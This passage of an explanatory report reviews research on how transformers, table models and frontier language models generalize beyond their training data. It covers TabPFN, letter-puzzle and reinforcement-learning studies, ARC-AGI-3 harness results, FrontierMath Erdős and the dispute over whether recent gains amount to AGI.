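| Symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average of the correct answers. It can be very high even if every answer is wrong. For example, if the correct answers have a standard deviation of 50 and each prediction is too high by one, R² is 0.9996 and the accuracy is zero.

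On the largest outputs, TabPFN v2 did about as well as a program that always repeats the largest output in the examples. This result agrees with the forecasting results. Version 2.5 follows trends beyond the range of the examples, but its answers are rarely exact, and it got none right in 70 of the 100 tables. Increasing the size of each table from 128 to 2,048 rows raised its accuracy on random rows to 62.0%, but its accuracy on the largest outputs rose only from 7.8% to 8.2%.

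Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula built from basic arithmetic operations, solved 72 of the 100 tables completely, so the examples usually contained enough information to find the rule.

The comparison favours symbolic regression, because its search used operations that suit these rules and only the basic inputs. TabPFN received about 45 columns on average, including derived ones such as logarithms and whether a number is odd or even. These extra columns are probably not the main cause of its failure, since they should matter less with more rows.

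Exact answers are also a demanding standard for a network trained on noisy tables. The original TabPFN's training tables come from weighted sums and simple functions, and if version 2.5 uses a similar mixture, a rule that multiplies three quantities may have almost no probability under that mixture. This can't explain the results on linear rules, which are weighted sums. On the 14 tables with linear rules, least squares found every large answer, while TabPFN v2.5 found only a third of them.

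### Rows from another population

Real tables can also shift because the examples describe one group of people and the queries describe another. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets with this kind of shift. In one, the models predicted whether people in the southern United States voted, given examples from the rest of the country.

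The metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 being chance. Scores were 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the new population, with the smallest losses on voting and the largest on a dataset about lead in children's blood, split by household poverty. These failures are much milder than those on large outputs. A voter in the South probably resembles many voters elsewhere, and a yes-or-no answer can't lie outside the range of the examples.

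Unlike earlier in this report, "out of distribution" in this study means that the queries in a prompt differ from the examples in the same prompt, whether or not TabPFN's training could have produced such a table.

Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real tables makes a model no more robust than training on synthetic ones. Their evidence is weak because they count TabPFN and a Google model called TabFM as trained on real data, yet they also say TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. *From Tables to Time* likewise describes TabPFN-v2's training tasks as synthetic.

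### Adding change over time to the training mixture

Helli and colleagues tried to fix one weakness of the original TabPFN by widening its training mixture. In the tables TabPFN was trained on, the relationships between variables stay fixed, but in practice they often drift. For instance, as a hospital's patients and treatments change, a model that once predicted mortality well gets worse.

In the new training tables, every row belongs to a time period, and some of the weights in the causal model change from one period to the next. A secondary causal model takes the time as input and outputs these changes, so several relationships can drift together and nonlinearly. The network learns to predict later periods from earlier ones.

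Suppose y = wx, and w is 1.0 in the first period, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the third. A predictor that assumes a fixed relationship would pool the three periods and estimate w at about 0.8, while one trained on drifting relationships can estimate 0.4 for the fourth period.

Helli and colleagues compared the retrained network with the original TabPFN, several tree-based methods and methods designed to handle drift on eight synthetic and ten real-world datasets. On later periods, the retrained network reached an accuracy of 0.744 and a ROC-AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.688 and 0.786 for the strongest alternative.

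The architecture's basic design didn't change, so the gain supports the view that the coverage of the training mixture matters a great deal. But this repair requires someone to anticipate the type of change and write a program that generates it. The experiments involve classification, so they don't show whether the same approach would let TabPFN predict numbers beyond the range of its examples. If TabPFN can't do this because its training tables were randomly divided into examples and queries, training on tables where the queries have the largest outputs should help.

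### Language models trained only on letter puzzles

TabPFN works with numbers in tables. To study language models with the same control over training data, researchers train them from scratch on artificial text.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Their puzzles use strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

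The models solved every puzzle that used a familiar pair of operations, but failed on new pairs in a revealing way.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct intermediate step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate-rotate, rotate-shift, shift-rotate | Shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate-shift, shift-rotate, shift-shift | Rotate-rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate-shift | Shift-rotate | 0% | 100% |
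| Shift-rotate | Rotate-shift | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the model applied the pair of operations it knew instead of the pair in the puzzle. Its answers were still right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Starting from ABCD, rotating and then shifting gives NOPQ and then OPQN, while shifting and then rotating gives BCDA and then OPQN. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which the order does matter, accuracy on the reversed pair was zero.

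The 0.01% in the first two rows is also a coincidence. For a string like ANAN, rotating and shifting give the same result. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning imitates patterns in the training data and does not follow logical rules. Their results show this for these models, but little in the training data favored learning anything more general. In the first row of the table, a shift in training was always followed by a rotation, so a network that always rotates after a shift, whatever the puzzle asks for, has no training error. The three training pairs are consistent with both this habit and the correct rule, just as weight vectors along one axis were consistent with both ordinary least squares and a method that ignores the other axis.

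Three tasks are also very few. In the linear regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, transformers trained on only a few tasks relied on those tasks too, and generalized to new ones only when the number of training tasks grew to thousands. A version of the puzzles with 50 operations and 2,000 of the 2,500 possible pairs in training would be a fairer test of whether a model can combine operations in new ways.

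Zhao and colleagues found that a model quickly generalized to the missing kind of puzzle once such puzzles made up about 0.015% of its fine-tuning data. They regard this fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But the result could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed and lacked only the fact that the two operations can occur in that order.

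### Other lengths and larger models

In the letter puzzles, models trained only on four-letter strings also solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. In one published five-letter example, the model produced a three-letter intermediate string and a four-letter answer. Here too, nothing in the training data indicated that length could vary. Zhao and colleagues got better results by packing the training text into segments in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths.

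Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments with models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights to check whether the original models were simply too small, and found the same pattern at every size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning data to learn a new pair, but did no better on puzzles that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

Two pretrained language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, were also fine-tuned on the puzzles. On new pairs of familiar operations, Llama solved 8.5% of the puzzles and Qwen solved 0.01%. After fine-tuning on puzzles with exactly two operations, Llama solved none with one or three operations, while Qwen solved none with one and 0.26% with three.

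This answers the objection only in part. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 puzzles each, or about 3 million puzzles, several for every possible four-letter string. Such heavy training on a narrow task can replace a model's general abilities with a fixed routine. A model that can no longer apply a single operation after practising two at a time has probably lost flexibility, since one operation is easier than two. The result shows that large models can learn narrow procedures from narrow data, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do before the fine-tuning.

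Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language.

They support their account with a theorem that bounds the average error on test data:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible error on a single problem. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For a new pair of operations, Δ is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 2B plus the other terms, although by definition it can't exceed B. The bound is uninformative whenever Δ is one half or more. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether a model will fail on new pairs, and the evidence that it does comes entirely from the experiments.

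### Longer problems and reinforcement learning

Training data that covers many lengths can improve results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems. A program writes each problem from a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo, in which some quantities depend on others. Difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations, which ranged from 2 to 10 in pretraining.

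They then applied reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. They ran it separately on problems of different lengths and tested each model on problems with 2 to 10, 11 to 14, and 15 to 20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out the lucky answers that appeared in the letter puzzles.

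One of their measures is pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. Comparing it with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, helps show whether reinforcement learning made new problems solvable or only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it only made the model more reliable, raising pass@1 but not pass@128.

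On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either stage of training and which the pretrained model had almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the reinforcement learning problems were much too easy or much too hard.

Very hard problems don't help because the model solves them too rarely for training to have anything to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 128 attempts will include at least one success 72% of the time, so training usually has something to reinforce. If it succeeds in only 0.01% of attempts, that chance falls to 1.3%, and nearly all the training effort produces no useful signal. Zhang, Neubig and Yue use the term "edge of competence" for the range of difficulty where training is productive.

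This result shows extrapolation only in length, because the longer problems use the same arithmetic operations and style of text as the shorter ones. The pretrained model's success rate on the longer problems was near zero but not exactly zero, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a very weak existing ability.

A second experiment varied the share of pretraining problems that took place in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These problems had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations per problem. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

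So a model needs some coverage of a setting in pretraining, but not full coverage. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so even 1% is about 100 million tokens, and a share of 0.1%, or 10 million, was too little. The experiments used only one model size, and a larger model might need less.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It continues next-token training, but on data closer to the final tasks. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Helli and colleagues similarly brought TabPFN's training distribution closer to its intended use.

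### An arbitrary rule for Llama

The training data of ordinary language models is largely unknown, but researchers can try to invent a task so arbitrary that the data almost certainly doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues, whose small transformers fitted every prompt with a function from the trained class, took this approach with Llama-3-8B.

Llama-3-8B represents each word as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 words and sorted them into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to the first 30 numbers of each word's embedding. Ten other words served as the labels. The prompt listed words with their labels, and the model had to label a new word.

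Llama-3-8B's accuracy was close to 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The older Llama-2-7B also failed. Both did much better on a version of the task in which the same few words and labels kept repeating, so copying an earlier label was enough.

To check that the rule was learnable, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer on many tasks of the same form, and it learned to solve new ones. The comparison with Llama is not quite fair, because the small transformer's embeddings had only 20 numbers per word, so it had far fewer irrelevant numbers to ignore.

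Sorting words into ten classes is also harder here than it sounds, because the rule contains 30 × 10 = 300 random numbers and any method would need many examples to estimate it well. An ordinary classifier fitted to the same examples would show how much of the failure is due to this, but Wang and colleagues compare Llama only with the small transformer. The rule also depends on the model's internal numbers rather than on meaning or spelling, so the labels would look random to a human reader, which is true of few tasks that people give to language models. The experiment is good evidence that Llama-3-8B has no all-purpose method for fitting linear rules to its embeddings, but weaker evidence about how it handles new rules based on meaning or spelling.

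### Familiar rules in an unfamiliar prompt

Another test by Wang and colleagues is closer to ordinary language. They took four simple tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word or translating it into French, and reversed the letters of every answer. In the opposites task, for example, the correct answer for "hot" is "dloc", "cold" backwards.

Llama-3-8B was more likely to reverse the word in the question, here giving "toh". Wang and colleagues argue that simple reversal is more common in text than reversal of an answer, and that the model therefore chose the more familiar rule even though the examples contradicted it. This resembles how small transformers select among function classes. But the errors may come partly from the difficulty of the task. The correct response takes two steps, and the model had to produce it without writing down the first. Language models also process text in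 chunks of several letters, which makes spelling backwards difficult.

In a third experiment, the model successfully selected among three criteria for sorting sentences: sentiment, topic and location. Each sentence in the prompt could be sorted by any of them, and the labels were meaningless strings such as "RqF". As the number of examples grew, the model's predictions increasingly followed the criterion the examples used. All three criteria are common in text, so the model only had to identify which one applied.

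### Whether successful regressions were new

Other results from the same period seem to suggest the opposite. In *From Words to Numbers*, Robert Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) gave large language models input-output pairs as text. According to Wang and colleagues, the models could learn various linear and nonlinear functions from these examples. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Jannik Kossen and colleagues, in which language models identified the authors of private messages that were not in the training data.

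Wang and colleagues reply that the tasks may have been familiar even if the exact examples were not. A model trained on much of the web has probably processed many tables of statistics, including some generated by similar functions, and many texts about authorship. Vacareanu and colleagues may therefore have tested new functions from classes the models had seen in training, and in the earlier experiments even small transformers did well on such functions.

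That reply could well be right, but it is hard to test. If the theory's defenders can explain every success by calling the task familiar and every failure by calling it unfamiliar, then no result from an ordinary language model could count against it. Those who believe the models learned something new have the same difficulty, because they can't show that the training data lacked similar functions. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a similar function.

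Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Nate Gruver and colleagues in which language models extrapolated time series about as well as specialized models. In some cases the language models appeared to combine a linear trend with seasonal fluctuations, which is very close to the sum of a line and a sinusoid that the transformer failed on in the 2023 experiment. One explanation is that language models have a more general ability to combine patterns. Another is that their training data includes many series with both a trend and a seasonal cycle, such as sales figures and temperature records, whereas the 2023 mixture contained no sums.

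### A newer language model on the same tables

The Llama models in these tests date from before 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Cheng and colleagues also gave their tables to a newer language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model received the example rows as text and had to supply the missing numbers.

On random rows, it did about as well as TabPFN v2.5. On the largest outputs, it got 39.2% right, compared with 8.9% for TabPFN on the same tables. It answered every large-output query correctly in 32 tables and none in 49, with few results in between. When it failed, its errors were often very large. This suggests that it either finds the exact rule or has no good approximation, whereas TabPFN v2.5 usually comes close without being exact.

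The accuracy on the largest outputs also depends on the type of rule:

| Type of rule | Tables | TabPFN v2.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 33.5% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Multiplicative | 11 | 0.3% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 19 | 6.5% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| With ratios | 7 | 17.6% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Other, such as rules with conditions | 49 | 1.2% | 26.7% | 58.2% |

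GPT-OSS-120B did far better on multiplicative rules than on linear ones. This is easier to explain if the model tries plausible formulas and checks them against the rows, since a product of a few quantities is an easy formula to guess. A method like least squares would show the opposite pattern, solving every linear table and no multiplicative one.

The prompt may also have helped the model guess. It included the column names and an identifier containing the name of the word-problem collection and the table number. From columns named for price and quantity, a model can guess that the answer is their product without using any of the numbers. The collection, GSM8K, is also a public benchmark, so the original problems may have been in the training data. Symbolic regression had no such hints. Testing the model on tables with meaningless column names and no identifier would show how much of the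 39.2% comes from the examples themselves.

The hints were less useful on the competition problems, which have more complicated rules. GPT-OSS-120B got 18.2% of the large answers right on these problems, and TabPFN v2.5 got none right. A simple polynomial formula that also includes the reciprocals of the inputs did as well as the language model, with 18.3%. Always repeating the largest output in the examples scored 10.4%.

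## Frontier systems on unfamiliar tasks and the dispute over generality

The failures described so far come from small transformers, table models and language models that newer systems have overtaken. Many readers nevertheless took the 2023 experiment on mixtures of function classes as evidence about the future of AI.

In November 2023, Business Insider presented the paper by Yadlowsky and colleagues as a blow to hopes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do anything humans can. Pedro Domingos told the outlet that "we shouldn't get too crazy about imminent AGI at this point". He wrote on X that the scale of the pretraining data had given some people the illusion that transformers generalize beyond it.

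Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that the paper "isn't even about LLMs" (large language models), although he was glad it had led many people to accept LLMs' limits. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, asked why anyone was surprised, since covering the test distribution in training is basic machine learning. In his view, language models work well because their training covers almost all the text tasks people care about. Sharon Zhou, who heads a company that trains models, wasn't troubled either, because developers can train a model further when it needs to learn something new.

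Domingos and Fan agree that transformers depend on the coverage of their training data. They disagree about how much this matters.

### From a small transformer to AGI

The argument against AGI needs several claims in addition to the experimental result:

1. Small transformers fail on functions outside their pretraining mixture.
2. The cause is the transformer architecture, not the networks' size, the type of data or the narrowness of the mixture.
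3. Commercial language models are also transformers, so they fail on tasks outside their training data.
4. AGI requires success on such tasks.
5. Larger transformers will therefore not lead to AGI.

The experiments show that small transformers often fail in this way, but they are much weaker evidence that the architecture causes the failures. In several cases, researchers reduced the failures by changing only the training data. Adding one kind of sum of waves to the training data let a transformer fit most other sums, and training on several input scales reduced the errors on new scales. Final layer normalization limits how large numerical outputs can be, but many of the failures involve answers well below that limit.

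It is also debatable whether AGI requires success outside the training distribution. If training covers nearly every task people care about, as Fan suggests, failures elsewhere might matter little in practice. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines AGI more strictly as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that needs large amounts of training data for every new skill would not qualify, however many skills it already has.

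### Size, text and unknown training data

The Google researchers' network had the same type of architecture as GPT-2 but only 9.5 million weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest GPT-2 model. Business Insider noted that the researchers had not used a more current model, but it overstated the network's size by describing it as GPT-2 scale.

Size alone does not seem to remove the failures. In the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues, models with 3 billion weights did no better than models with 62,000 on puzzles their training data didn't cover. But all the models trained on the same narrow data, so the comparison can't show what happens when model size and data variety increase together, as they have in commercial systems.

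A small network can also do well on difficult puzzles if it is trained for them. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 24% as the best competition score in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the first is for a private set of puzzles and the second is for the public leaderboard.

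Unlike the numerical prompts of 2023, a text prompt can describe a new task, for example by stating that a function is the sum of a line and a wave. Writing numbers as text also avoids the limit that layer normalization places on the size of predictions. The network in Naim, Bolte and Asher's experiments had to produce each prediction as a single bounded output, but a language model can write 1,000,000 a few digits at a time, and at each step it only has to choose the right piece of text.

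But text doesn't guarantee better generalization, since the letter puzzles were text too.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the training data of commercial models is unknown, whereas the 2023 finding is about functions absent from a known training mixture.

A model's answers sometimes show what it was trained on. ARC puzzles can be written as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's annual analysis, reports that models trained on ARC data use the correct colours without being told them. These models had evidently learned the format before the test. Knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle, but it makes the puzzle more familiar than its designers intended.

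### Reasoning steps, tools and search

The 2023 transformer had to make each prediction in one pass through its 12 layers, so it could not write down a candidate formula, compare it with the examples and try another. A current language model with access to a computer can write and run a short program that fits a line plus a sinusoid by searching over frequencies. The network's inability to do that search in a single pass then no longer matters much.

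Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference such a procedure makes on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Their paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describes a harness called Schema. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its input, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Schema has the model write each game's rules as an executable program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan.

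OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. A combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99%.

These scores favor Schema because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the scores. The games were also public, and one entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that results on public games did not reliably predict results on the official leaderboard. Even so, the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for the reruns alone to explain, so a low score with a basic harness can greatly underestimate what a set of weights can do.

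Schema also supplies part of the method. Its designers knew that modelling a game's rules and using that model to plan would help, just as the designers of the ridge-regression hybrid knew that ridge regression suited their task. The result shows that the underlying model could carry out the method, but not that it would have come up with the method itself.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In ARC-AGI-3, the system receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no instructions. It has to find out what the objects are, how they behave and how to win by taking actions. Each game has several levels.

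ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and humans could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Scoring 100% requires completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. A typical person would probably score below 100%, because the baseline excludes people who did not finish a level, and about half of those who finished needed more actions.

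The best verified score at release was about 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The results in the table come from ARC Prize and, for the last three models, from Faisal's report on the standard harness.

| Model, with test date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
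|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it is well above the model's standard score.)

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. During a game, the model has to select what to record in the notes it carries forward. The second set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

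These features had already changed results before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level using the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series, considers such settings fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings "that are available to all API users". By that standard, the Provider Adapter is acceptable and Schema is not.

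The table's standard-harness column allows a comparison between developers, while the adapter column shows what a model can do with the memory its developer gave it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely published comparisons set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. With the standard harness for both models, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

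Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was its main problem in the standard harness, where its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including "none". Because that setting left little hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the gain probably came from better access to the history of the game. The winning paper in the 2026 competition also supports this explanation. Faisal says that Alexis Fox and her co-authors gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions, and let it search the record with code.

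Human players keep their memories between moves, so the adapter is closer to the human test in one respect. But ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to remember. No model had solved the games this way by early December 2026.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

With the adapter, Astra had a high completion rate and also used few actions. At its maximum effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions, because it thought a system might need far more exploration than a person even when it eventually solved a game.

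The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A system can therefore learn from one clean test of a rule, which is rarely possible in a laboratory, a business or a conversation.

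Efficiency can also be measured in money rather than actions. The standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts. Costs may fall quickly, but they matter under a definition that requires learning as efficiently as a human.

OpenAI was more willing to use the term. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and that "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

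### Signs of training on similar games

Training on similar puzzles could explain much of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that this may have let the company train on such puzzles. Annotators could have labelled useful actions and failed attempts, and reinforcement learning could have rewarded exploration and planning. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained on the hidden games.

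Like ARC-AGI-3, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark Witness consists of interactive puzzle games, but developers had much less reason to prepare for it. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It beat Opus 4.8 by a far smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3.

The results on individual games resemble those of the small transformers. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from this genre, although his benchmark results can't show what data Anthropic used.

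Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one poor result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing much worse overall. The objection is reasonable, because a few games can't establish a pattern. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. A general improvement combined with some specialized training would produce these results.

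Some models that do well on older ARC-AGI tests do poorly on the newer ARC-AGI-3. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.8% respectively. If these models had a general method for discovering rules, we might expect them to score higher on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and long memory, which the older tests do not, so a model could be good at inferring rules and still fail.

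### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Testing a model on unsolved problems rules out one kind of training on the test, because the training data cannot contain a correct solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, all open in August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and significance.

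A model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has a computer algebra system and a collection of mathematics papers but no internet access. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one with a counterexample to a conjecture and the other with a proof. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and other agent set-ups, which brought the total to 5 problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Every successful attempt on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the budget alone could explain why those problems are missing from the official score.

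The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematical research. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore find a valid argument and still fail to finish the formal proof within its budget.

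The low initial score also became outdated quickly. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count of 17 is not a benchmark score, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation or how many attempts its proofs required.

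Larger claims followed in November. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three separate automatic checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. *AI #196*, by Faisal and thezvi, also reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

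If these proofs hold up, they show that AI systems can produce important results that were not in their training data, but not that the type of task was new. The models had trained on a great deal of mathematics, and a new theorem may need only a new combination of known techniques. An unsolved problem could therefore be like a new function from a familiar class in the controlled experiments.

But the small transformers did poorly on combinations too, such as sums of waves they had trained on separately. A system that combines known techniques into a proof mathematicians had failed to find for decades is doing much more than choosing among complete solutions from its training data.

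### Three readings of the results

The most persuasive argument for attributing the gains to coverage is that developers now create training data for whatever they want a model to do. Reinforcement learning can generate practice on any task where software can check the result, such as games, computer programs and formal proofs. Ning expects interactive puzzles to progress as coding did, with models mastering simple tests before developers add harder and more varied ones. On this view, a new benchmark stays outside the training distribution for only a few months. The controlled experiments offer some support, since a small amount of the right data often fixed a failure.

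The argument that the models use general methods begins with what they do during a game. Astra recorded unfamiliar mechanics in a compact notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two moving parts. In a more advanced harness that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt calls the model a step change in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

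A procedure of this kind can work on rules that no training game contained, as long as the model can express them in code and test them. Its success is also consistent with training coverage being important. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on weight vectors from part of a sphere, and once that part was large enough, the transformers learned a method that worked on the rest. Broad training on games and programs could similarly have taught Astra to test hypotheses. If so, the disagreement is about how wide a range of tasks the method works on.

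Others think current designs are insufficient. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, argues that predicting text doesn't give a system an adequate model of the physical world, and that planning requires a different architecture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalize unreliably outside their training data and should be combined with symbolic programs. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School uses the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that exceed humans in some areas and are unreliable in others.

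The best evidence for this view is that the successes come from tasks with clear feedback. A game shows the effect of each action, and Lean rejects an invalid proof. According to the summary of ARC Prize's 2025 analysis, repeated refinement succeeds only if the model has enough knowledge of the domain and software can verify the feedback signal. Much human work lacks such a signal. ARC Prize is developing a fourth test, planned for early 2027, for what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

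The 2026 results are still a problem for the sceptics. Astra built working models of unfamiliar environments, although they were small and deterministic. Its use of programs resembles the combination that Marcus recommends, but the neural network wrote the programs itself. Whether this counts for or against him depends on whether his claim is about neural networks alone or any system built around one.

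### Why a benchmark score cannot settle the question

A score measures how many tasks a system solved. Determining whether those tasks lay outside its training distribution also requires knowing its training data. Methods that agree on every test task receive the same score, even if they would differ on other tasks. Similarly, several regression methods made identical predictions on the training functions but different ones elsewhere.

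Suppose a model has a 90% chance of a very high score if its developer trained it on thousands of similar games, and a 95% chance if it learned a general method. A very high score then multiplies the odds in favour of the general method by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely helps to distinguish the two explanations.

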